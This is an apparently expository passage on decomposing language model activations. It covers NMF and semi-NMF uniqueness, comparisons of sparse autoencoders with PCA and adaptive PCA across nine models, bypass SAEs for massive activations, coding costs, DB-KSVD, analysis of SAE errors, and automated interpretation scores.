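Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) can only add components to a reconstruction, whereas PCA and ICA can also subtract them. Large components therefore can't cancel each other in NMF, and under some conditions the dictionary is unique even without assuming that features are independent. However, most language model activations contain negative numbers, so researchers have to allow negative values in the dictionary and require only the coefficients to be non-negative, which removes the guarantee of a unique dictionary.

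### Parts that cannot cancel

Lee and Seung (1999) introduced NMF in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*, using 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels. Here $X$ has one row per photograph and one column per pixel, and each of the 49 rows of $D$ is an image. They compared NMF with clustering and PCA, using 49 directions for each method. Clustering, which assigns every face to a single direction, produced typical whole faces. PCA produced distorted whole faces, many without obvious visual meaning, because it rebuilds a face by adding some directions and subtracting others. NMF produced localised pieces such as mouths and noses, in several versions and positions.

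Many NMF coefficients are exactly zero, although the objective has no sparsity term. If an unconstrained fit would give a component a coefficient of −0.3 on some face, the best non-negative value is often zero. The same applies to the entries of $D$, which is why a nose component is blank outside the nose.

Lee and Seung also factorized word counts from 30,991 encyclopaedia articles into 200 components. The factorization represented the article on the United States Constitution by combining a component containing "supreme" and "court" with another containing "president" and "congress". It also separated two meanings of "lead", which was prominent in one component with "copper" and "steel" and in another with "rules" and "law". When they applied ICA to the faces, the components again resembled whole faces. They attributed this to ICA's assumption that components are independent, since the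 parts of a face tend to occur together.

### The multiplicative updates

In its least-squares form, NMF minimises $\lVert X - CD\rVert^2$ subject to $C \ge 0$ and $D \ge 0$. Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, start from positive matrices and alternate between two updates:

$$C_{ij} \leftarrow C_{ij}\,\frac{(XD^\top)_{ij}}{(CDD^\top)_{ij}}, \qquad D_{jk} \leftarrow D_{jk}\,\frac{(C^\top X)_{jk}}{(C^\top C D)_{jk}} .$$

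The numerator $(XD^\top)_{ij}$ is the dot product of activation $i$ with direction $j$, and the denominator is the same dot product for the current reconstruction. The coefficient grows when the reconstruction contains too little of direction $j$, because the ratio exceeds 1, and shrinks when it contains too much. Since the ratio is non-negative, a positive coefficient can't become negative, and the update needs no separate step to enforce the constraint.

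The rule is gradient descent with a separate step size for each entry. Half the squared error has gradient $CDD^\top - XD^\top$ with respect to $C$, and subtracting this gradient with step size $C_{ij}/(CDD^\top)_{ij}$ gives the first update. Lee and Seung proved that the rule never increases the error. The rule may still settle at a poor solution, because finding the best NMF is NP-hard in general and an entry that reaches zero stays there.

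### When NMF finds the right parts

Even a perfect fit doesn't guarantee the right dictionary. Take two features with coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$, and mix them by some amount $\delta$:

$$c_1' = c_1 + \delta c_2, \quad c_2' = c_2 + \delta c_1, \qquad D_1' = \frac{D_1 - \delta D_2}{1-\delta^2}, \quad D_2' = \frac{D_2 - \delta D_1}{1-\delta^2}.$$

Multiplying this out gives $c_1'D_1' + c_2'D_2' = c_1D_1 + c_2D_2$, so the reconstruction is identical, but each new coefficient depends on both features. NMF can exclude such mixtures in two ways. A small positive $\delta$ makes an entry of $D_1'$ negative if feature 2 uses some neuron that feature 1 does not. A small negative $\delta$ makes $c_1'$ negative if feature 2 is ever present without feature 1. Uniqueness therefore depends on zeros in both matrices. For any number of features up to $d$, the factorization is unique if every feature has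 a neuron that no other feature uses and sometimes occurs without any other feature.

Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, proved uniqueness for a more realistic case in which parts never occur alone. They consider pictures of an object with several moving parts, each of which can be in several positions, and treat each part in each position as one direction. Their theorem has three conditions:

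1. Every picture is a non-negative sum of these directions.
2. Each direction has a pixel that no other direction uses.
3. The data contain every combination of positions.

Any exact factorization with the right number of components then recovers the true directions, apart from their order and scale. ICA assumes the coefficients are independent, so its model does not fit these pictures, where a limb in one position can't also be in another.

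Their test data, called Swimmer, consist of 256 images of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's algorithm found all 16 limb positions, but several of them also contained traces of the torso. The torso is present in every image, which breaks the theorem's conditions. Each image contains exactly one left-arm position, for example, so adding the torso to all four left-arm directions reconstructs the data as well as giving the torso its own direction.

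A shared mean in a model's activations also makes the factorization ambiguous, and subtracting the mean would create negative entries. The ambiguity is worse if every entry of $X$ is well above zero. For example, if activations have two entries and neither is ever more than three times the other, the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ reconstruct the data exactly. So do $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, and so does any pair with one direction between $(1,0)$ and $(3,1)$ and the other between $(0,1)$ and $(1,3)$. Donoho and Stodden show that strictly positive data always allow many factorizations.

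The second condition is also hard to satisfy in a language model. It requires each feature to have a neuron that responds to no other feature, but people usually decompose activations because neurons respond to several features. It also makes the directions linearly independent, so the theorem can't cover more features than dimensions. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) gives weaker conditions for some components to be unique even if others are not, and an algorithm that checks these conditions for a given factorization. This is more useful in practice, but most results of this kind still assume that the number of components equals the rank of the data.

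Even on images, NMF does not always find parts. Lee and Seung themselves warned that it might fail on objects seen from very different angles, and later experiments produced components that were not sparse.

### Semi-NMF

Strict NMF suits the ReLU activations of older MLPs because those activations are never negative. Many recent models use gated MLPs, which pass one linear map of the residual stream through a nonlinear function and multiply the result, entry by entry, by a second linear map. The second map's output can be negative, so the product can be too. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, chose semi-NMF for MLP activations for this reason.

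Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, define semi-NMF as

$$\min_{C \ge 0,\; D}\ \lVert X - CD \rVert^2 ,$$

where $X$ and $D$ can have entries of either sign. They arrived at it from k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to one of $m$ clusters and represents it by the cluster's average. If every row of $C$ contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, this objective is exactly that of k-means, and the rows of $D$ are the cluster averages. Semi-NMF relaxes the assignment, so a point can belong to several clusters in any non-negative amounts.

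Their algorithm starts from a k-means solution with 0.2 added to every coefficient, and then repeats two steps. With $C$ fixed, the best dictionary is an ordinary least-squares solution:

$$D \leftarrow (C^\top C)^{-1} C^\top X .$$

With $D$ fixed, the algorithm splits each matrix $A$ into its positive part $A^+$ and the magnitude of its negative part $A^-$, so that $A = A^+ - A^-$, and updates the coefficients by

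$$C_{ij} \leftarrow C_{ij}\sqrt{\frac{(XD^\top)^+_{ij} + \big[C(DD^\top)^-\big]_{ij}}{(XD^\top)^-_{ij} + \big[C(DD^\top)^+\big]_{ij}}} .$$

The numerator contains the terms that increase the coefficient, and the denominator contains the terms that decrease it. When all entries are non-negative, the fraction is the same as in NMF, except for the square root.

Adding a large enough constant to $X$ makes every entry non-negative, so a method for non-negative data can be used. This is simpler, but Ding and colleagues concluded that it is not a satisfactory alternative. They tested it on a benchmark called Wave, where they scored each method by how well its clusters matched known classes. Shifting the data lowered Semi-NMF's accuracy from 0.59 to 0.50, about what k-means scored on the original data.

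Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, criticise the multiplicative update. It is slow, it can divide by zero, coefficients can become stuck at zero, and a falling error doesn't guarantee that it reaches even a local optimum. They prefer to update one component at a time. For one activation $x$, the best value of $c_j$ with everything else fixed is

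$$c_j \leftarrow \frac{1}{\lVert D_j\rVert^2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\big(x - \textstyle\sum_{i\neq j} c_i D_i\big)\cdot D_j\Big).$$

The result still depends on the starting point. On random matrices with 80 components, for which the optimal error was known, this method's error was on average 5.5% above the optimum from random starts and 1.9% above it from k-means starts. It reached the optimum from a start based on the singular value decomposition (SVD), the calculation behind PCA. Shafran and colleagues used the multiplicative update with random starts, so their results may understate what semi-NMF can do.

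### What a free dictionary costs

Without a constraint on $D$, $\delta$ can be positive in the two-feature mixture. Both new coefficients remain non-negative, the reconstruction doesn't change, and the entries of the new directions can have any sign. The data lie in the cone of non-negative sums of the directions, and any wider cone that encloses it with the same number of edges also contains the data. Donoho and Stodden conclude that non-negative coefficients alone are not enough to define a factorization.

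Gillis and Kumar show that requiring non-negative coefficients is a weak constraint, because semi-NMF with $m$ components can always match the best unconstrained fit with $m-1$. Given any $k$ directions with coefficients of either sign, we can add one more direction, $D_{k+1} = -(D_1 + \dots + D_k)$. The $k+1$ directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every coefficient of an activation doesn't change its reconstruction, and a large enough amount makes them all non-negative. For centred data, the best FVU of semi-NMF with $m$ components therefore lies between those of PCA with $m$ and $m-1$ components.

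Requiring non-negative coefficients often doesn't make the approximation any worse. If some direction has a positive dot product with every non-zero activation in the best rank-$m$ approximation, semi-NMF can match that approximation exactly. Non-negative data almost always meet this condition, and Gillis and Kumar question whether semi-NMF of such data makes sense, since a simple transformation of the SVD already solves it. Uncentred activations with a large shared mean, such as Pythia's, probably meet the condition too. The solution Gillis and Kumar construct usually gives each component a coefficient of zero on only one data point, so it is far from sparse.

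Experiments by Ding and colleagues agree with this analysis. Over seven datasets, between 82% and 99.9% of semi-NMF coefficients were non-zero. They also tested a variant called convex NMF, which requires every direction to be a weighted average of data points, so the cone can't extend beyond the data. Between 49% and 64% of its coefficients were non-zero. On a small example with two components, the SVD and semi-NMF had almost identical errors, 0.27940 and 0.27944, while convex NMF had an error of 0.309. Making the coefficients interpretable requires some further constraint, and that constraint worsens the fit.

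### The triangle again

Non-negativity is more useful when a method also looks for sparse codes. In the example of three features 120 degrees apart, when features 1 and 2 are active at strength 1, the sparsest signed code is $(0,0,-1)$, which wrongly attributes the activation to feature 3. An L1 penalty also favours this code, because the magnitudes of its coefficients add up to 1, compared with 2 for the correct code, $(1,1,0)$. Requiring non-negative coefficients rules out $(0,0,-1)$ and makes $(1,1,0)$ the sparsest code.

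Likewise, every activation in the plane has exactly one non-negative code that contains a zero, and that code also has the smallest sum. It matches the true feature strengths whenever at most two features are active. If all three are active, each value is too low by the strength of the weakest feature, so strengths of 1, 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.7, 0.5 and 0.

This assumes that the dictionary is known. Semi-NMF with three components may not find it, because any three directions that surround the origin reconstruct the whole plane perfectly. For example, the reversed directions $-D_1$, $-D_2$ and $-D_3$ do so, but feature 1 alone then needs two non-zero coefficients, $(0,1,1)$, instead of one. The squared error is zero either way, so only a sparsity penalty can favour the true dictionary.

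### Semi-NMF compared with a ReLU SAE

A ReLU SAE minimises the same squared error over the same kinds of matrices, with some additions:

| | Semi-NMF | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients $C$ | non-negative | non-negative |
| Dictionary $D$ | either sign, any length | either sign, usually unit length |
| Subtracted offset | none | learned bias $b_d$ |
| Finding the coefficients | iterative fit for each activation | one pass through a learned encoder |
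| Sparsity of coefficients | not in the objective | L1 penalty |
| Number of directions | usually below $d$ | usually well above $d$ |

In Gillis and Kumar's construction, semi-NMF with $d+1$ directions can reconstruct any data perfectly from an arbitrary basis. Without a sparsity penalty, a larger dictionary therefore adds nothing, and the coefficients need not be meaningful. Shafran and colleagues make the dictionary sparse by keeping only the largest entries of each direction after fitting. This limits how many neurons a component involves, but doesn't directly limit how many components are active on a token.

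The encoder also limits which non-negative coefficients an SAE can use. Semi-NMF can use every set of coefficients that an SAE can compute, so after subtracting the same offset, the best semi-NMF with the same number of directions fits the data it was fitted to at least as well as the SAE does. An SAE computes each coefficient once, directly from the activation, whereas semi-NMF's componentwise update subtracts what the other components already explain before computing each coefficient, and repeats this process.

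In the triangle, for example, when feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.4, a single pass of dot products misses feature 2. Starting from zero, the repeated update gives $(0.8, 0.3, 0)$ after one round and $(0.95, 0.375, 0)$ after two, and converges to the correct $(1, 0.4, 0)$. An SAE's learned encoder could do better than plain dot products, but it still makes only one pass.

Semi-NMF takes more computation, however, because it has to solve for a separate coefficient in $C$ for every component on every token. For the 8 billion activations and 4,096 latents that Bricken and colleagues used, $C$ would have 33 trillion entries, whereas their SAE has about 4.2 million weights. For a small dataset, though, $C$ is a useful record of how strongly each component contributes to each token, and Shafran and colleagues use it to select the texts from which they label components.

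### Earlier non-negative dictionaries

Sparse non-negative codes for language are older than SAEs. In 2012, Brian Murphy and colleagues factorized word co-occurrence statistics using non-negative coefficients, an L1 penalty and a dictionary whose entries could be positive or negative. This is the SAE's objective without the encoder. In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (2019), Zhang, Chen and colleagues decomposed word embeddings into "word factors" and used them to improve several embedding methods on analogy tests. They also mentioned preliminary results on transformers.

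*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun et al., 2021) extended the approach to the layers of BERT, treating each activation as a sum of "transformer factors" with sparse, non-negative coefficients. Shafran and colleagues describe this work as based on NMF, but BERT's activations have both positive and negative entries, so the dictionary must too, which makes the method closer to a sparse semi-NMF. Yun and colleagues used the factors mainly for linguistic analysis and did not test them by steering, whereas later work on SAEs and semi-NMF does.

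Researchers studying image classifiers could use strict NMF because many vision networks have non-negative activations. *CRAFT* (2022) factorizes these activations into a small "concept bank" and coefficients for each image. To break a concept down further, it factorizes an earlier layer's activations on images that contain the concept. *CRAFT* uses NMF rather than the SVD or ICA because NMF is fast and earlier work had found its concepts meaningful to people. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan et al., 2023) uses NMF to extract concepts from text classifiers. Both methods look for a few concepts that explain a classifier's decisions, so the limit on the number of components matters less than it would for a full inventory of a language model's features.

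### Features with two meaningful signs

Non-negative coefficients are a poor fit for a feature that is meaningful in both signs. For example, a model might use one direction for sentiment, with praise at one end and criticism at the other. PCA or ICA could represent this with one component. Semi-NMF needs two components in opposite directions, and strict NMF can't represent it because reversing a non-negative direction makes it negative.

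Giving each end of 100 such features its own component would take 200 components. But 101 are enough to reconstruct the same data perfectly, so squared error alone doesn't favour separating the ends, even when semi-NMF has 200 components. A sparsity penalty would favour separating them, because each feature would then need only one active component at a time.

Steering can also work better with the reverse of a direction, even though semi-NMF never uses the reverse to reconstruct an activation. Shafran and colleagues test every direction with both signs, because some directions may suppress a concept instead of promoting it, and keep whichever sign works better. SAEs have a related problem with steering vectors, which may need negative coefficients on some latents.

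However, two opposite ends do not always belong to one feature. Toy networks often store two unrelated features in opposite directions, which saves space. A signed component would merge them, while non-negative components can keep them apart. A single feature with two ends and two separate features can produce exactly the same activations, so factorizing $X$ cannot determine which of these a pair of opposite components represents. Distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as whether the texts at the two ends are related in meaning, or whether steering in opposite directions has opposite effects.

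## Which method reconstructs activations best for a given number of coefficients?

For the same number of coefficients per token, an SAE reconstructs activations much better than PCA. This is consistent with the Eckart-Young theorem, which applies only to methods that use the same directions for every token, whereas an SAE uses a different set for each. However, the coefficient count excludes the bits needed to record which directions the SAE used, and the compute and memory needed to learn and store the dictionary.

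The comparison needs a limit on the number of coefficients, because a full PCA or ICA basis reconstructs every activation exactly. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) includes a full PCA baseline with perfect reconstruction, but its L0 (the average number of nonzero coefficients) is about equal to the width of the model, so it isn't sparse.

### Choosing directions for each token

Adaptive PCA uses PCA's components but, like an SAE, chooses which ones to use for each activation. It computes all $d$ coefficients of an activation, keeps the $k$ largest in magnitude and sets the rest to zero. Because the components are orthogonal, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients, so keeping the $k$ largest minimizes the error for that basis.

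In the hypothetical model with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and 20 features active on each token, fixed PCA with 20 components explains less than 4% of the variance and the true dictionary explains all of it. Adaptive PCA, which keeps each activation's 20 largest coefficients, explains a little over 17%, because the 768 coefficients are roughly Gaussian with similar variances. Most of the improvement from fixed PCA to the true dictionary therefore comes from having the right directions to choose from.

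Another orthogonal basis could do better than adaptive PCA, because PCA's axes are optimized for keeping the same components for every activation. Suppose two features have orthogonal directions, but PCA's axes lie at 45 degrees to them. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, both PCA coefficients have magnitude 0.71, and keeping only one loses half the squared length. With axes along the two features, one coefficient would reconstruct the activation exactly.

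### Sixty-four coefficients in nine models

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) compared these methods on residual stream activations from the middle layers of nine models. They trained TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ and four times as many latents as dimensions, on five million tokens of Wikipedia text. In these models a single direction holds most of the variance, so they measured the FVU outside the first principal component, which they called the content FVU.

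Both PCA methods used 64 coefficients in addition to the first component. Fixed PCA used the next 64 components, and adaptive PCA used the 64 largest remaining coefficients for each token. The standard SAE was at a slight disadvantage because its 64 latents also had to reconstruct the first component. The bypass SAE handled the first component separately, as the PCA methods did. The last column gives the share of the gap between fixed PCA and the standard SAE that adaptive PCA closed.

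| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | Standard SAE | Bypass SAE | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.545 | 0.362 | 0.141 | 0.138 | 45% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.336 | 0.211 | 0.116 | 0.115 | 57% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.439 | 0.304 | 0.151 | 0.150 | 47% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.660 | 0.528 | 0.229 | 0.226 | 31% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.745 | 0.639 | 0.282 | 0.276 | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.247 | 0.233 | 24% |
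| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.595 | 0.472 | 0.316 | 0.212 | 44% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.523 | 0.426 | 0.207 | 0.204 | 31% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.522 | 0.435 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 28% |

The SAE reconstructs activations best in every model, and in most of them the learned dictionary contributes more than adaptive choice of components. Within the Pythia family, adaptive choice closes a smaller share of the gap as the models get larger. The fixed budget may partly explain this, because 64 coefficients are an eighth of the width of Pythia-70M but only a sixty-fourth of that of Pythia-6.9B.

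These figures come from the activations used for training, but overfitting doesn't explain the SAE's lead. On unseen text, the standard SAE's content FVU was 0.141 for GPT-2, 0.255 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.330 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

Adaptive choice can matter more for other kinds of data. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the same test to vectors that two models compute for each pixel of a map. With 16 coefficients, adaptive PCA closed 67% of the gap to an SAE for one model and 50% for the other. It explained 88% and 72% of the variance, compared with 71% and 49% for keeping the 16 largest raw entries. PCA's axes were therefore a much better basis than the original ones.

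### The bypass SAE

Massive activations are the reason for treating the first component separately. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, this component holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If its share is $w_1$, the FVU splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} .$$

SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, so the ordinary FVU is close to $(1-w_1)$ times the content FVU, where $w_1$ is the first component's share of the total variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where $w_1$ is 99.9%, the SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but leaves 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

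Delisle and Tan's main finding is that the most important latents were less reproducible than latents chosen at random. They measured a latent's importance by how much the model's loss rises when that latent is set to zero in the reconstruction. About 47 of GPT-2's 50 most important latents had no match in an SAE trained from another random seed, compared with about 27 of the 50 chosen at random.

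The cause is that an SAE can build one direction out of many different pairs. Let $v$ be the first component and $u$ any direction orthogonal to it. The two unit vectors

$$D_\pm = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u$$

reconstruct $a v$ exactly if each has the coefficient $a/(2\cos\theta)$, because the parts along $u$ cancel. Every choice of $u$ and $\theta$ works equally well, and the TopK loss does not distinguish between them. At 60 degrees, both coefficients equal $a$. Removing one latent then leaves an error of squared length $a^2$, three quarters of it along $u$, where the activation had no content at all. Such a latent looks important because removing it breaks the cancellation.

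An L1 penalty does distinguish between these solutions, because the two coefficients add up to $a/\cos\theta$, which is smallest when the latents point along $v$. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to the TopK loss for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred across seeds rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

The bypass removes the problem without changing the loss:

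1. Find the first principal component of the centred training activations.
2. Subtract each activation's projection onto it.
3. Train the SAE on what remains.
4. Add the projection and the mean back to the SAE's output.

With the bypass, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents recurred across seeds in the seven models where important latents had been unusually unstable or nearly so. The bypass also lowered content FVU on unseen text, by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. On tokens with massive activations, standard SAEs for three of the models had used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with the first component.

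The bypass SAE uses 65 coefficients, 64 for latents and one for the first component. Cutting it to 63 latents, for a total of 64 coefficients, preserved 99.4% of the improvement in Qwen and 68% to 80% in three other models. Whitening the activations before training worked about as well for Qwen's content, with a reduction of 39.4% compared with 37.6% for the bypass, but it raised the total error to 2.4 times the standard SAE's.

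Published FVUs need the same caution. For Qwen Scope, a released set of SAEs, the content FVU was typically about 99 times the total FVU. After Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of activations with extreme norms, the two were almost equal.

### The cost of naming the latents

Fixed PCA needs to record only its coefficients, since the components are the same for every token. An SAE also has to record which latents are active. According to *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), identifying $k$ latents out of $m$ takes $\log_2\binom{m}{k}$ bits. The SAEs for Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B have 16,384 latents, so identifying 64 of them takes about 600 bits, enough to store 75 more PCA coefficients at 8 bits each. An SAE with 64 active latents therefore uses about as many bits per token as PCA with 139 components.

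Delisle and Tan did not report PCA with 139 components, but their figures put a lower limit on its error. Because components are ordered by variance, the next 75 can't explain more per component, on average, than the first 64. In Llama-3.1-8B, 64 components explain 31% of the content variance, so 139 explain at most 67% and leave at least 33% unexplained, compared with 25% for the standard SAE. For Pythia-6.9B, PCA leaves at least 44% and the SAE 28%. GPT-2's smaller dictionary takes about 444 bits, and the lower limit for PCA (14.6%) is only just above the SAE's 14.1%. For Qwen and the Gemma models, the limit is too loose to show which method is better.

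Adaptive PCA also requires recording which components are used. Specifying 64 out of 4,095 takes about 471 bits, so quadrupling the number of directions adds only about two bits per active latent, or roughly 130 bits in total. In Llama-3.1-8B, FVU falls from 0.585 to 0.247 with these extra bits.

The number of PCA coefficients that take as many bits as one SAE latent depends on how each is encoded. PCA could store its weaker coefficients with fewer than 8 bits, and an SAE could use shorter labels for common latents. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) uses a simpler upper bound of $\log_2 m$ bits for each active latent, or 896 bits in this case. In its example, an SAE describes a GPT-2 activation in 1,405 bits, while storing all 768 entries at 7 bits each takes 5,376. But the SAE's version contains reconstruction error, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

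Grouping directions can reduce the number of bits needed to record which ones are active. *Structuring Sparsity* arranges directions in blocks, so that one label switches on a whole block. Naming 16 of 4,096 blocks of four directions takes about 148 bits, while naming the same 64 directions individually takes about 600. On activations from a vision model, this kind of code took fewer bits than an ordinary SAE at the same permitted error.

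### Training and storing the dictionary

A low L0 is easy to reach with a large enough dictionary. If each of the five million training activations had its own direction, one coefficient would reconstruct any of them exactly, and identifying that direction would take only 23 bits. But the dictionary would be as large as the data and useless for new text.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the SAE's dictionary contains 67 million numbers, and its encoder contains another 67 million. PCA stores 262,000 numbers with 64 components and 17 million with the full basis. At 16 bits per number, storing the SAE's dictionary adds about 215 bits per token when spread over five million tokens, and a negligible amount when spread over billions.

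*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reduces storage by allowing each latent only a few non-zero decoder entries. A full direction in Pythia-70M has 512 entries. Using 50 cuts the number of learned decoder values about tenfold, and using 7 cuts it 73-fold. Fidelity falls gradually with fewer entries.

SAEs also take more computation to train than PCA. Delisle and Tan's SAEs processed 82 million activations, counting repeats, whereas PCA needed one pass over a million. Computing the SAE encoder's scores alone took about 330 times as many multiplications as building PCA's covariance matrix.

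### Does the gain need a neural encoder?

The SAE's lead over adaptive PCA could come from its sparse, overcomplete dictionary or from something particular to its encoder. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, the fast version of K-SVD, learned the same kind of dictionary without a neural encoder. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. **Find the coefficients.** Matching pursuit selects the direction with the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on the remainder until it has used its budget.
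2. **Improve the dictionary.** For each direction, the algorithm collects the tokens that use it, computes what the other directions leave unexplained there, and replaces the direction with the best single one for that remainder.

The DB-KSVD experiments used dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384 directions, trained on 2.6 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with 20, 40 or 80 coefficients per token. One SAEBench measure is how closely the model keeps its original loss when reconstructions replace the activations. On this measure, with the 4,096-direction Gemma dictionaries, DB-KSVD beat the ReLU SAE and was competitive with newer SAE designs. The other settings showed similar trends. Sparse overcomplete coding is therefore enough to match SAEs at this scale.

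A test on DINOv2 vision models compares the dictionaries more directly, because Valentin and colleagues used matching pursuit to find the coefficients for both. With 32 coefficients, the DB-KSVD dictionary explained 81.7% of the variance in the larger model and the SAE dictionary explained 79.4%. In the smaller model, the figures were 87.5% and 81.2%. DB-KSVD had two advantages. It learned its dictionary with matching pursuit, while the SAE learned its dictionary with a different encoder. About half of DB-KSVD's coefficients were also negative, compared with about 5% of the SAE's, and a dictionary that allows negative coefficients offers as many options as one twice its size that doesn't.

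In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B but replaced the encoder with a stronger search for coefficients at the same L0. The total FVU fell by only 3% to 5%, so the encoder's single pass doesn't cause most of the SAE's error, at least with a dictionary trained for that encoder.

DB-KSVD's speed depends on the hardware and settings. The eight-minute run used 4,096 directions and 20 coefficients on a machine with 128 workers, and the method needs about 80 GB of memory. With 80 coefficients, a batch took 338 seconds instead of 5 seconds, so 40 batches would take nearly four hours.

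### Reconstruction error and the model's loss

FVU weights every direction by its variance, but the model may depend heavily on a direction with little variance and ignore one with a lot. A more direct test replaces the activations with their reconstructions, runs the rest of the model, and measures the cross-entropy loss, the error in predicting the next token. Researchers often report the loss recovered:

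$$\frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{recon}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}} ,$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model and $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}}$ the loss when zeros replace the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Zeroing a whole layer of the residual stream usually ruins the predictions, so even a harmful reconstruction can score close to 1.

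*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* uses a stricter measure, the amount of training compute needed to produce a model with the same loss. With a 16-million-latent SAE inserted, GPT-4 had the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Among SAEs with the same design and L0, loss closely tracked squared error as the dictionary grew. The relation was looser across designs, and TopK improved on earlier SAEs more in loss than in squared error.

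Across models, the content FVU predicts the increase in loss poorly. Pythia-70M had the lowest content FVU of Delisle and Tan's nine models, 0.113, but the second-largest increase in loss, 0.176 nats per token. Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B had similar content FVUs, 0.284 and 0.255, but their losses rose by 0.238 and 0.089 nats per token, or about 27% and 9% in perplexity. The bypass lowered GPT-2's content FVU by only 2.2% but its added loss by 8.3%, and it lowered Qwen's added loss by 44%.

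An error's effect on the model's loss depends on its direction as well as its size. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that SAE errors raise the loss more than random errors of the same length. According to Engels and colleagues, two later studies found that this gap disappears when the random errors are replaced with errors that point from one real activation towards another. Moving an activation towards another real one apparently raises the loss more than moving it the same distance in a random direction.

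None of these results compares PCA and SAEs on loss with equal numbers of coefficients. Delisle and Tan measured the added loss only for SAEs, and SAEBench's PCA baseline keeps every component, so it trivially recovers the full loss. Given the large gap in FVU, SAEs would probably do better, but the Pythia-70M figures show that the gap in loss could be quite different.

### What SAEs leave unexplained

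Engels and colleagues found that an SAE's errors can be partly predicted from the original activations, so they are not just random noise. They used about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models to fit a linear map from the activation to the SAE's error. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and less for SAEs with more latents. A linear function of the activation also explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length for most SAEs, though less in the first and last few layers.

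Missing features would produce this pattern. If the dictionary has no direction for some feature, the feature's whole contribution stays in the error, and a linear readout can recover it approximately from the activation. Shrinkage would also make the error linearly predictable, but the predicted error would then have a cosine similarity near 1 with the activation, and the measured similarity was about 0.5.

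The rest of the error, which is nonlinear, may be harder to remove. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew at the same L0. In other layers it fell somewhat. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error, the FVU was 0.59 for the nonlinear part and 0.54 for the linear part. The stronger search for coefficients hardly reduced the nonlinear part either.

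Both parts raise the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise. If it stays constant as latents are added at a fixed L0, the FVU can't fall below a certain level. Engels and colleagues infer this from the SAE sizes available and haven't proved it. They take their results to suggest that some subspaces are hard to code sparsely, and they propose giving SAEs a low-rank dense channel for these. The bypass SAE is the smallest example of this design, with one principal component alongside the sparse dictionary.

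## Are principal components as easy to explain as SAE latents?

Most principal components are harder to explain than SAE latents, but the first few dozen can be exceptions because they often track a broad property of the text. The belief that classical methods produce less interpretable features than SAEs goes back to experiments Cunningham and colleagues ran in 2023, mostly on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. *SAEBench* extended the comparison with PCA to larger models, but a 2026 audit found that some of SAEBench's measures are unreliable.

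### How the 2023 tests scored a direction

Cunningham and colleagues used automated interpretation, in four steps:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, compute the direction's coefficient on every token, and rescale the coefficients to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 most active fragments, with their coefficients, and ask it to describe when the direction is active.
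3. Give GPT-3.5 only the description, and ask it to predict the coefficient of every token in five other highly active fragments and five random ones.
4. Correlate the predicted and actual coefficients over all 640 tokens.

A meaningful direction can get a low score if its description is poor. In preliminary tests earlier in 2023, the group found a latent that GPT-4 described as responding to the dollar sign. The description scored 0.38, but the latent was also active on pound and euro signs, so a broader description would probably have scored higher.

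The comparison tested SAE latents against PCA, ICA, random directions and the individual entries of the activation. ICA ran on less data than PCA and the SAEs because it converges slowly. With 150 directions per method, SAE latents scored far above principal components in the early layers of the residual stream. The lead shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. The paper suggests that features in later layers may be more complex, and easier to explain by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them.

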